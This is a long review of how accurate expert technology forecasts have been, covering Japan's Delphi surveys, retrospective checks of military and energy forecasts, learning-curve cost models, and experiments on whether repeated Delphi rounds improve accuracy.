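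In communications and electronics, another technology was often the first to meet a need the experts had correctly foreseen. The fifth survey forecast wide use of car navigation based on an optical-fibre gyrocompass by 2004, but drivers got satellite navigation instead. It also forecast that an international version of ISDN, a digital telephone network, would reach almost every country by 2004, but the internet made that unnecessary. Strict scoring counts both forecasts as failures, but the first would still have helped a ministry prepare for drivers with electronic navigation.

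A specialist in gyrocompasses can judge how quickly gyrocompasses will improve, but has no special knowledge of what satellites will cost, whether drivers will pay or whether voters will accept a nuclear waste site. Surveying more specialists in the same field would not supply that knowledge.

### Why fewer topics were fully realised

The share of fully realised topics fell with each successive survey, from 28% to 10%. The judges assessed each survey after nearly the same number of years, so differences in elapsed time cannot explain the decline.

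One possible cause is that the topics became harder. The Institute for Future Engineering classed topics as short-, medium- or long-range according to when the experts expected them to be realized. Short-range topics made up 24.2% of the first survey, 31.7% of the second, 26.8% of the third, 13.0% of the fourth and only 1.7% of the fifth. With fewer easy topics, we would expect fewer complete successes after twenty years, even if the experts were just as good at forecasting.

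This is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. If short-range topics had one rate of full realisation in every survey and all other topics had another, those rates would have to be about 89% and 9% to produce both the 28% of the first survey and the 10% of the fifth. The second survey had the largest share of short-range topics, and at those rates 34% of its topics would have been fully realised, but only 21% were.

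The mix of topics also changed. The share about a technology coming into widespread use rose from 19% in the first survey to 31% in the third, then fell to 27% by the fifth. The Institute for Future Engineering points out that these topics are hard to judge, because use spreads gradually and depends on social conditions, and that many were counted as partly realised. This fits the table, where the partly realised share rose while the total of full and partial successes stayed close to 70% from the third survey on. If a partial success scores half a point, the fall is much smaller, from 46% in the first survey to 39% in the fifth.

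Repeating topics may also have made the later lists harder. The organisers set a higher target when a solar cell reached the old one, and they asked again about cancer treatments that had not arrived. Yokoo notes that most of the failed topics appeared in more than one survey, so the same topic could count as a failure several times.

Changes in the judging could also have affected the results. The share of topics marked as not realised fell from 36% for the 1971 survey to 16% for the 1977 survey, then rose to 29% for the 1982 survey. It seems unlikely that the experts of 1977 were so much better than those of 1971 and 1982. The judging was done five times over twenty years, and a slightly different standard for "partly" realised would be enough to produce such a jump.

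The forecasts may also have become worse, but the falling percentage is poor evidence for that. To test this, the judges would have to compare topics of the same kind that the experts had forecast for equally far ahead. The Institute for Future Engineering notes in the later experts' favour that the few fully realised topics from the fifth survey had high importance ratings, whereas many of the important topics in the first survey had not happened.

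### The surveys of the 1990s

NISTEP later commissioned a check of its fifth, sixth and seventh surveys (1992, 1997 and 2001). The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) describes the method. The researchers first searched press releases and news reports for evidence on each topic. They then sent an online questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts about the topics they could not settle objectively. People with experience of technology foresight made the final decisions in meetings and interviews. This is better than asking a panel for its impression, because a reader can in principle look up the evidence, but it still leaves the hard cases to people from the same community that produces the forecasts.

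The check covered 1,596 topics, and again about 70% had been fully or partly realised. The topics included 147 from the fifth survey that had already failed once, and 1,065 from the seventh. If all 147 had failed again, the rate for the remaining topics would be about 77%, and if all had succeeded by now, it would be about 67%. Where the seventh survey had set a higher target for a topic from the sixth, or had moved the topic from development to practical use, the researchers scored the later version, which made the test somewhat harder.

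The researchers could call a topic partly realised if only some of the several developments it listed had happened, or if its definition was unclear but the development had happened to some extent. A vague forecast was therefore more likely than a precise one to count as at least partly realised. The researchers also subdivided full realisation by whether scientific progress or public demand had brought the development about.

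The 70% figure was stable across surveys from 1971 to 2001, which is reassuring because it means the organisers consistently chose topics on which science and industry went on to make progress. Yokoo also points out that the lists sometimes include rival technologies that cannot all succeed, so nobody should expect 100%. But the experts' contribution was to estimate the dates, and there is much less evidence on how accurate those estimates were.

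### Experts with a stake in the answer

The people who know most about a technology often work on it, and they may benefit if the government thinks it is important and coming soon. NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) reports that 47% of the 2,900 experts who answered its survey worked at universities, 29% at companies and 15% at public research institutes. Two thirds were aged 50 or over. When asked what the government should do, respondents in all twelve subject groups ranked a national strategy and the training of the next generation highest. The results included a list of 120 topics on which Japan should concentrate, 90 of them in energy, resources and the environment.

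A researcher answering such a questionnaire could try to influence the result by giving a date that is too early. But a technology that will arrive next year needs no research grant, and one that is forty years away may seem hopeless, so a date 10 to 20 years ahead is the most useful for someone who wants funding. The dates for cancer treatment stayed in roughly that range for decades. We would expect this from experts who were gaming the survey, but also from honest experts who saw promising research and underestimated the obstacles.

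Life science provides some evidence against simple self-interest as an explanation. Its researchers depend heavily on public money and have as much reason as anyone to promise early results, yet by the judges' count they were often too cautious. The failed forecast of cloning for 2015 was also too late. Yokoo does not break down the results by who gave which answer. A direct test would compare the accuracy of dates from people who work on a technology with that of dates from people in neighbouring fields. If the insiders' dates were earlier and less accurate, the insiders could still be sincere, but readers would know to adjust those dates.

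Britain's Technology Foresight Programme, launched in 1994, included a Delphi survey. According to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science office, the government meant the programme to tie public spending on science more closely to wealth creation and the quality of life. The experts who answered the survey therefore had good reason to think the results could affect budgets, including their own.

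The dates may have had less influence than the experts hoped or feared. A review by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, praised the openness of the Delphi survey but found the timetable far too tight. The programme's 15 panels came under pressure to reach conclusions before anyone had fully analysed the data. *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003) records that the organisers dropped the Delphi survey in the next round. They put less weight on setting priorities and more on encouraging a culture of thinking ahead.

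Political aims can also affect how organisers design a survey. *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022) compared such surveys with a six-step standard for a sound Delphi process, examining two in detail and analysing the content of all 42. Such surveys average about 2,000 participants and can include up to about 450 items. The review assessed the quality of the procedure and did not measure how many of the forecasts came true.

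One of its concerns was whether the organisers asked participants for the reasons behind their numbers, and how they summarised those reasons for the next round. RAND's organisers did both in 1964, but with panels of about 15 people. Collecting and summarising reasons from 2,000 people on hundreds of items is much more work. Belton and colleagues speculate that political influences explain the differences in design, including the need to show that many experts took part. If they are right, national surveys are harder to run well partly because they need many participants to look authoritative.

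Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the second round of Japan's survey changed the median date for only about a fifth of the topics, typically by two or three years. Those changes are small compared with errors such as the 18-year error for cloning.

### A small Delphi survey after thirty years

A much smaller survey has had its dates checked more directly. In 1987 the psychologist Frederick Parente asked 50 licensed professionals whether and when 31 possible developments in cognitive rehabilitation therapy would happen. This therapy helps people recover mental abilities such as memory after a brain injury. In *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, Finley and Parente (2019) compared the forecasts with what had happened.

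They used national statistics, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to check whether the developments had occurred. They asked 12 other professionals, most of whom had been practising at the time of the first survey, when the developments had occurred. About 80% of the forecasts of whether something would happen were right, or roughly 25 out of 31. Most of the errors were developments that the panel expected but that did not occur. The forecast dates were accurate to within one to five years and tended to be underestimates, which probably means that the panel expected events too early.

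On both counts this looks better than the Japanese record, plausibly because the panel was forecasting changes in its own profession, some of which its members could help bring about. It did not have to foresee the price of solar cells or a discovery in another field. But this check has weaknesses too. Parente helped grade his own survey, and the 12 professionals had to remember when changes had occurred over a period of up to thirty years. With only 31 developments, a different verdict on three would move the score by about 10 percentage points.

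Parente's panel could also say that something would not happen, so Finley and Parente could check whether the panel more often predicted events that did not happen or ruled out events that did. Japan's ninth survey let respondents answer "will not be realized", but the published realisation rates do not count experts' correct doubts as successes.

### Whether the dates were supposed to be right

NISTEP's stated aims support Cuhls's view that these surveys exist to guide policy, not to predict. In its overview of the twelfth survey (2024), NISTEP states that the purpose is to provide evidence for government science policy, in particular the Basic Plan, which sets Japan's priorities for science, technology and innovation. Two decades earlier, NISTEP prepared the eighth survey as source material for an earlier Basic Plan and worked directly with the government's science council. For the ninth,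 the organisers chose topics by asking what people should do to reach future goals.

On this reading, a forecast year is partly a target. When experts forecast a cancer drug by 2023, they may have meant that researchers could develop one by then if the country made the effort. The survey question doesn't state that condition, so if the drug fails to arrive, the experts can say the effort was too small, and nobody can show that they were wrong.

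NISTEP does offer the results for uses in which the year matters. In its overview of the twelfth survey, it proposes them as reference material for setting research and development targets and for company and university research roadmaps, which are largely lists of dates. The organisers have also put more work into the dates over time. In the ninth survey they asked for two dates per topic, the year the technology would exist somewhere in the world and the year people in Japan would be able to use it. They would have had little reason to ask for both if the timing were unimportant.

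The harm a wrong date does depends on the decision. A health ministry that read the 1977 forecast and funded research into the spread of cancer made a reasonable choice, even though the treatment did not arrive in 1993. The research would have been worth funding even with a forecast of 2030, because the disease was important. But an official who relied on the forecast that Japan would be disposing of high-level nuclear waste by 2009 would have built too little temporary storage, and would have discovered the mistake only when the storage ran out.

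## Other technology forecasts, from military equipment to energy costs

Other researchers have looked beyond Japan's surveys, pooling forecasts from many authors and comparing them with what happened. Albright did this for Kahn and Wiener's list, and Kott and Perconti did it for military technology. Fye and colleagues checked about 300 technology forecasts in work for the US Department of Defense. The consulting firm behind that work later ran a larger check for Open Philanthropy, reported in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). It covered only forecasts of ten years or more, but added subjects such as population and the economy.

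| Study | Forecasts checked | Years ahead | Judges | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Eight technologists and futurists | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Mostly up to 20 | The firm's analysts | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | The firm's analysts, using published sources | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | Ten US Army scientists | 76% |

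The gap between 14% and 76% probably reflects differences in scoring more than differences between the forecasters. Kott and Perconti's judges counted any technology that existed by 2020 as a success, however early it had arrived, whereas Fye and colleagues' 30% rule treated a technology that arrived much earlier than forecast as a failure. The two figures therefore measure different things, although Kott and Perconti describe their result as much higher than the 14%. Comparisons within each study are more informative.

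Few of these forecasts came from surveys. The military forecasts came from five publications, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Most of the forecasts Mullins checked came from scenarios, computer models and trend analyses published by bodies such as the United Nations and NASA. The studies therefore show how predictable technology has been for informed people in general, and only partly show how well expert panels predict it.

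### Why computing forecasts did better

Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations into nine fields. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and that no other field did better than 50%. The judges gave their highest ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their lowest to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles. An average field had only about 11 items, so a single verdict could change its score by nine points, but one or two doubtful verdicts could not explain a gap of 30 points.

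Kott and Perconti found a similar difference thirty years later:

| Type of military technology | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 95% |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 94% |
| Command and control | 81% |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 75% |
| Protection | 67% |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 66% |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 50% |

The first three types, which mainly handle information, averaged 87% over 38 statements. The four physical types averaged 65% over 43. If half credit is counted as failure, 32 of the 38 information forecasts were right, compared with 27 of the 43 physical ones. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap of this size would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time if both groups were equally predictable. The real probability is probably somewhat higher, because the calculation treats the statements as independent and several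 concern the same technology. For example, one forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform, so at least one of them had to be wrong.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data didn't explain why. In Japan's surveys, a high share of the forecasts about information technology were fully realised. Computing forecasts have therefore done better in four sets of forecasts with different authors, periods and judges, which makes this the best-supported pattern in the track record.

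Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment had already been improving steadily and getting cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend and ask what people would do with better, cheaper equipment. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a check of predictions in MIT's magazine *Technology Review*, supports this indirectly. It found the forecasts poor and suggests that they gave too much weight to scientific advances and too little to components, such as computer chips, that had been improving quickly for decades.

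If this explanation is right, any technology with a long record of steady improvement should be easier to forecast, and areas of computing without such a record may be no easier to forecast than other technologies. In 1964, RAND's panel expected a machine that could pass an IQ test by 1990. Japan's experts expected programmers to write large systems quickly and without errors by 2009. Both forecasts were about what programmers would achieve with better hardware, which is harder to extrapolate than hardware prices.

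### Knowing whether and knowing when

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from quantitative methods, such as fitting a trend to data, were the most accurate, but expert judgement produced the highest number of forecasts that eventually came true. These findings are compatible because accuracy depends on the forecast date, while a forecast that came true late still counts as eventually coming true.

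Suppose a group of experts and a group of trend analysts each made ten forecasts in 2000 for events in 2010. A forecast succeeds if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. A scorer checks all twenty in 2025.

| | Happened in 2007–2013 | Happened at another time | Had not happened by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Trend analysts | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Eight of the ten events the experts predicted happened, compared with six of the trend analysts'. But the experts got the date right only three times, while the trend analysts did so five times. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

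This could be true, because an engineer may know that nothing in physics rules out a device and that several companies want it, without knowing how long the work will take. Extrapolating a trend, by contrast, automatically produces a date. But experts could also achieve a high realisation rate by predicting developments that were already likely, and almost any plausible event will happen if the scorer waits long enough.

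The later study doesn't repeat the finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and trend analysis is better at predicting when. Mullins reports that 19 of the 58 events forecast by expert judgement (33%) had happened, whether or not on the predicted date, compared with 52 of the 78 forecast by quantitative trend analysis (67%). The experts also did worse on timing. Almost all of these expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 study, so they can't settle how good experts are in general. The original finding is plausible, but it rests on one study.

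The RAND forecasts also show that an average error can mislead. Two thirds of the experts' events had not happened, so they had no arrival date and Mullins could not include them in the average error. The expert forecasts that came true did so about six years earlier than predicted, on average, which makes the panel look too cautious. Such an average leaves out controlled fusion power, for example, which the panel expected in 1986.

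Mullins also concludes that long-range forecasts overall are as likely to be early as late. This conclusion has the same problem, since 187 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis had no arrival date. Many of the events they predicted are already overdue, so the forecasts were probably too optimistic overall.

### Horizon and method in the larger study

The evidence is mixed on whether forecasts become less accurate as they reach further ahead. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast, and only its method and its horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The success rate fell from 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years to 14% for longer ones. Mullins found no such decline, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 36% beyond twenty.

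Part of the difference comes from the range of horizons. Mullins had no forecasts shorter than ten years, so she couldn't have seen a drop at around ten. The 30% window also widens with the horizon. If the typical error grows in proportion, the success rate stays the same even though the forecasts become much less useful for planning.

Neither point explains why Mullins's long-range forecasts succeeded more than twice as often as those of Fye and colleagues, but the choice of documents may. Open Philanthropy picked its documents partly for their analytical rigour, and their success rates ranged from less than a fifth for RAND's 1964 study to about two thirds for NASA's *Outlook for Space*. Kahn and Wiener's book scored 38%, not far from the 45% that Albright's judges gave its list of innovations. Because the documents differ so much, adding or removing one or two could create or hide an effect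 of horizon.

The same problem affects the comparison of methods. In Mullins's study, quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time and expert judgement 16%. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from RAND, whose panels predicted things like fusion power and Moon bases, while half of the quantitative forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population. Cities grow slowly, and most of the people who will live in them in twenty years have already been born, so a panel of experts might have predicted their populations just as well.

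Mullins also compared each method with a random guess, which she calculated would succeed 21% of the time. After outliers were removed, experts succeeded in 10 of 58 cases, or 17%. She tested whether experts did clearly worse than guessing, found that they did not, and concluded that every method beats an uninformed guess. But a failure to show that experts are worse is not evidence that they are better. Trend analysis, with 38 successes out of 78, clearly did better than 21%. The experts' results are consistent with being slightly better than guessing, slightly worse or no different.

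A fair comparison would test experts and models on the same questions at the same time. Researchers have come closest to this with forecasts of energy costs.

### How a learning curve becomes a forecast

Many manufactured goods get cheaper as companies make more of them. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. This rule is known as Wright's law, the resulting line is a learning curve, and the percentage is the learning rate. In symbols,

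*C* = *C*₀ × (*X*/*X*₀)^(−*b*)

where *C*₀ is the cost when producers have made *X*₀ units in total, *C* is the cost when they have made *X*, and *b* measures how fast the cost falls. The learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*b*). A forecast takes four steps:

1. Collect past costs and production. Suppose a device cost $200 when manufacturers had made 1 million, $160 at 2 million and $128 at 4 million. Each doubling cut the cost by 20%, so the learning rate is 20%.
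2. Estimate future production. If total output reaches 32 million in ten years, it will double three more times.
3. Apply the learning rate to each doubling: $128 × 0.8³ is about $66.
4. Vary the assumptions to get a range. With a learning rate of 15% and only two doublings, the cost is about $92. With 25% and four doublings, it is about $41.

The main alternative is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. If the device has been getting 7% cheaper annually, this method forecasts a cost of about $62 in ten years. It needs no estimate of production, but it would give the same forecast even if production stopped.

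Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past date, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

*From Sputnik to Starship*, a recent paper on space launches, forecasts launch costs by assuming that the payload sent to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average rate from 2010 to 2025. On the fitted curve, the average cost of launching a kilogram then falls from roughly $3,800 today to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. The forecast depends on the starting year because costs have fallen faster with each doubling of payload since about 2010. A forecaster who thinks the faster decline was temporary would expect higher costs.

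*The structure of technological learning* finds that cost forecasts for electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, can differ even with the same learning rate, because forecasters have to decide which designs' production to count. Suppose manufacturers have built 9 units of an old design and 1 of a new one, and later reach 12 and 8. Total production has doubled once, from 10 to 20, so a 20% learning rate cuts the cost by 20% if experience with either design helps both. If only experience with the new design counts, its production has doubled three times and its cost falls by 49%.

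Modellers can also calculate the range by computer. *Protocol for evaluating the economic viability of adiabatic compressed air energy storage* describes a method in which the computer alters each past cost at random within its likely measurement error, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting forecasts becomes the range. This range accounts for errors in the old data but not for a change in the trend itself.

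### Experts against models on energy costs

Energy experts often give a range as well as a best estimate, so researchers can check whether the ranges are well calibrated. If far fewer than nine in ten of their 90% ranges contain the actual cost, the ranges are too narrow.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies with costs in 2019. Meng, Way and colleagues also calculated what models based on Wright's law and Moore's law would have forecast from the data available at the time. The comparison covered forecasts made no more than ten years ahead. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, describes the forecasts' ranges as 90% ranges (5th to 95th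 percentile).

Some of the experts' ranges contained the 2019 cost, but the models' ranges did so much more often. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Because the experts and models forecast the same quantities, this is better evidence for quantitative methods than Mullins's comparison of RAND with population reports. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the actual cost, and the experts' ranges for 2030 are generally narrower than the models'. But for experts who claimed 90% confidence, giving too narrow a range is itself an error.

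Models and experts were both too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by government policies and social and market forces. They also warn against concluding that models are better in most cases, because they compared only a few related technologies over one period. If a single change in policy or interest rates lowers the cost of six technologies at once, six wrong forecasts may count as little more than one independent error.

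### Wind experts, asked twice

The best-documented case is wind power. *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues) reports a 2015 survey of 163 wind specialists. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports a follow-up survey of 140 specialists five years later, and checks how accurate the first forecasts had been so far. The surveys asked about the levelised cost of electricity, which spreads the cost of building, financing and running a wind farm over all the power it produces.

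Experts gave low, middle and high estimates of the cost. They saw a 10% chance that the actual cost would be below the low estimate and a 10% chance that it would be above the high one. The actual cost should therefore fall between the low and high estimates about 80% of the time.

Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of onshore wind fell by 28–36% and the cost of offshore wind by 28–49%, depending on the source. Both costs ended up below the median expert's low-cost scenario, and the vast majority of individual experts had also set their low-cost scenarios too high.

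Some of this was bad luck. Interest rates and steel prices fell, and the organisers had told the experts to ignore changes in the wider economy. But accounting for these factors narrows the gap for onshore wind by only about 5% of the cost. The experts also seem to have underestimated how far auctions would push developers to cut prices. They correctly identified larger turbines as the most important source of savings, but expected turbines to grow more slowly than they did. By 2019, less than a third of the way through the forecast period to 2030, turbines had grown nearly half as much as the experts expected for the whole period.

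A learning curve would have done no better than the experts for onshore wind. Over the long term, each doubling of capacity had cut the cost by 10–20%, and the experts' middle estimates fitted that rate, but from 2014 to 2019 each doubling cut it by 35–46%. For offshore wind, extending the past trend would have done worse than the experts. Costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so the extended trend would probably have shown further increases. The experts correctly expected costs to fall, though not by nearly enough. Expert judgement can beat a trend when people in the industry know of a reason for the trend to change.

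Wiser and colleagues also looked at which experts had done best, and found that an expert's employer made no difference. For onshore wind, the more accurate experts tended to know whole wind farms and markets rather than individual components, and to know several regions. For offshore wind, they tended to belong to a group the organisers had picked in advance as leading experts. Accurate forecasters also expected lower costs and left more room between their low and middle estimates. Costs fell so far that anyone optimistic about wind in 2015 would have scored well, so one five-year period can't show whether these people are better forecasters.

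The second survey's cost forecasts for 2050 were 43% lower than those made five years earlier for onshore wind, and 54% lower for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed. The change came mostly from a lower starting point, as the experts expected roughly the same percentage decline as before. For onshore wind, their new estimates imply a learning rate of about 13%, back in line with the long-term trend. This may prove right if the fast decline of 2014–2019 was exceptional, but otherwise the experts have again forecast too slow a decline.

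### Adjusting for the errors

The evidence that experts' ranges are too narrow extends beyond wind forecasts. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of old forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with outcomes falling outside the stated ranges too frequently. Kahn and Wiener, who were nearly certain about a list that proved less than half right, seem to have made the same mistake. Readers have good reason to widen a narrow range from experts, although these studies don't show by how much.

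These forecasts give less guidance on which way to move the middle estimate. Energy specialists have been too pessimistic about costs, even though many work in the industry and might be expected to promote it. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. But RAND's panel was far too optimistic about fusion. Someone who moved every forecast earlier because of the errors about solar panels would have made the fusion forecast worse.

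The kind of product may explain part of this. Factories make solar panels in huge numbers, so producers get many chances to improve them, whereas a power station is a large project that engineers partly redesign each time. For 2030, the models of Meng and colleagues forecast lower costs than the experts do for more modular technologies, which consist of many similar units, and higher costs for less modular ones. The actual costs in 2030 will show whether the experts' forecasts were too high for the first kind and too low for the second.

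This distinction also suggests a different use for experts. A new technology has too little production history for a learning curve, and experts are poor at forecasting its cost directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from Sievert and colleagues in which experts instead rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. The researchers then assign the technology a learning rate from older technologies with similar ratings. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Those costs were already known when the researchers ran the test, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

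## Whether several rounds of questions make experts more accurate

Researchers can average experts' answers after a single round of questions. A Delphi survey adds at least one more round, which takes weeks, and some participants drop out. For accuracy, the extra rounds are worthwhile only if the final average is closer to the truth than the first.

### What averaging does by itself

In *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion*, Dalkey (1969), who had helped develop Delphi at RAND, explained why a group's answer is usually safer than one expert's when nobody can tell which panellist knows most. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. If the true year is later than the median, for example, every answer earlier than the median is further off. Similarly, the error of the mean is never larger than the average error of the individuals.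 Dalkey called this a very weak claim, and it holds even when the whole panel is badly wrong.

How much averaging helps depends on whether the experts make the same mistake. Let *b* be the error they share and *s* the typical size (the standard deviation) of their individual errors around it. If the individual errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of *n* experts is

*b*² + *s*²/*n*

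Suppose experts' dates are five years too early on average, and individual answers typically differ from that average by ten years. The typical error is then about 11 years for one expert, 6.7 years for the average of five and 5.5 years for the average of twenty. With two thousand experts it is still 5 years, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

This is consistent with Rowe and Wright's (2001) advice in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* to use 5 to 20 panellists. They cite two experiments, with groups of 3 to 11 people, in which larger groups did not clearly do better. In Dalkey's data, the error was still falling at 29 people, his largest group.

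### Why people change their answers

A second round can reduce the shared error only if better information spreads through the panel. Rowe and Wright describe a theory of how this could happen, which the psychologist Frederick Parente and a co-author published in 1987. In this theory, well-informed panellists keep their answers because they have grounds for them, while less informed panellists move towards the group's average. The average then shifts towards the well-informed panellists' answers, and so towards the truth.

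The rival account is that people move towards the majority whether or not it is right, so a well-informed minority may give way as easily as anyone else. An intermediate possibility is that the least confident people move most, which improves accuracy only if more confident people tend to know more.

All three accounts predict that the answers will move closer together. Suppose five experts, A to E, forecast the year of an event that happens in 2040, and that D and E know the subject best. The organisers announce the average, 2030, and some of the experts move their forecasts halfway towards it.

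| | First round | Only A, B and C move | Everyone moves | Only D and E move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 2025 | 2025 | 2020 |
| B | 2024 | 2027 | 2027 | 2024 |
| C | 2026 | 2028 | 2028 | 2026 |
| D | 2038 | 2038 | 2034 | 2034 |
| E | 2042 | 2042 | 2036 | 2036 |
| Average | 2030 | 2032 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Range in years | 22 | 17 | 11 | 16 |
| Error of the average | 10 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The range of estimates narrows in every case, but the average improves only when the less informed experts change their estimates. The range is narrowest when everyone changes their estimates, and the average is then exactly as wrong as before. Before 2040, an organiser could not tell from the ranges which of these had happened.

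Most Delphi surveys announce the median, which makes improvement harder. The first-round median here is 2026. It changes only if C changes their forecast or another expert's forecast moves to the other side of the median, and experts who see only that number have little reason to revise their forecasts in these ways.

A 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright supports parts of both accounts. The panellists who were more accurate in the first round changed their forecasts less, as the hold-out theory predicts. But the changes also depended on whether panellists saw the group's averages, saw other members' reasons without any averages, or answered again with no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least often, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. The other two groups made bigger changes, which did not tend to make their forecasts more accurate.

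### RAND's experiments with students

In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate facts they did not know, such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965 and the number of women marines at the end of the Second World War. Groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. Between rounds, the students normally saw the median and quartiles of the previous answers.

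First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. In the second round they moved much closer together, and the group median became more accurate more often than not. However, Dalkey found that accuracy improved much less dramatically than agreement. In one test, 23 students answered 20 questions. After they saw the summary, their median was closer to the truth on eight questions, further away on four and unchanged on eight. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three, which improved nine medians and worsened eight.

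In another test, two groups of five alternated between meetings and anonymous questionnaires. The questionnaires were more accurate on 13 questions and the meetings on 7. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

Dalkey also checked whether groups that agreed more were more accurate. The correlation between the spread of a group's answers and the error of its median was 0.26, which he considered too low to be interesting. Averaged over many questions, though, a wider spread went with a larger error. The errors were also larger than the scatter of individual answers could explain, so the students shared some mistakes.

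### Delphi against other methods

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the experiments up to that time and counted which method had been more accurate:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of separate answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| An ordinary meeting | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The 12 wins are weaker than they look. According to Rowe and Wright's 2001 chapter, only five of these studies reported a statistically significant improvement over rounds, and two of the five may have used the same data. In five others, Delphi was ahead more often than not, or by a margin that could be due to chance. The remaining two found an advantage only under certain conditions; in one, repetition improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. The count also doesn't measure the size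 of the improvement, which Rowe and Wright accept may be too small to justify the time and expense.

Woudenberg's harsher 1991 review, *An Evaluation of Delphi*, found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments. He thought the consensus it produced came mainly from pressure to conform, which the statistical summary transmits. The two reviews differ partly in how much weight they give to a series of small, often insignificant advantages. These advantages are some evidence that Delphi helps a little, but they would not persuade anyone who expected a large effect.

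Delphi's advantage over a single round may also come from experts thinking about the question twice. Testing this requires a control group that answers again without seeing anyone else's answers. Rowe and Wright cite two studies with such a group, and in these the feedback either added nothing or made the answers worse. Most feedback in such experiments consisted only of averages. If an organiser plans to send only a median, asking people to reconsider in private might work just as well.

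More recently, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face to face meetings nominal groups Delphi and prediction markets*, divided 227 people into 11 groups per method and gave them ten factual questions. The methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi did as well as ordinary meetings on eight questions and better on two. But the task did not depend on knowledge that only some members had, so participants had little to learn from one another. An expert panel that combines, say, engineers and economists could gain more.

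### Whether factual questions can stand in for forecasts

Experimenters like almanac questions because they can score the answers the same day. Dalkey argued that these questions resemble forecasts because people do not know the answer but can estimate it from related things they know. He added that the few results he had from short-range predictions looked similar.

Sackman rejected the comparison in *Delphi Critique* (1975), the book version of the criticism he had made at RAND a year earlier. He thought settled facts and complex future events were alike only in the trivial sense that anybody can have an opinion about them.

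Experiments that used real forecasts have been inconclusive. In a 1966 doctoral study, Robert Campbell had graduate students make short-term forecasts of 16 economic indicators. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them and the other groups on 2. Sackman objected that the other groups had no leader and that the indicators were partly related, so the 13 successes were weaker evidence than they seemed. In Klaus Brockhoff's experiment, published in 1975, Delphi groups were more accurate than face-to-face groups on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts, although Rowe and Wright note that the forecasts may simply have been harder.

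Almanac questions can show whether feedback spreads knowledge that some members of a group already have. This matters for a forecast about next year, when one panellist may know of a product about to go on sale. It matters much less for a forecast thirty years ahead, which may depend on a discovery that nobody on the panel can know about. Almanac experiments include no surprises like the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Success on questions about telephones in Africa is therefore a reason to expect modest gains on short-range forecasts, but very little reason to trust a date in the 2050s.

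### What repetition did in Japan's tenth survey

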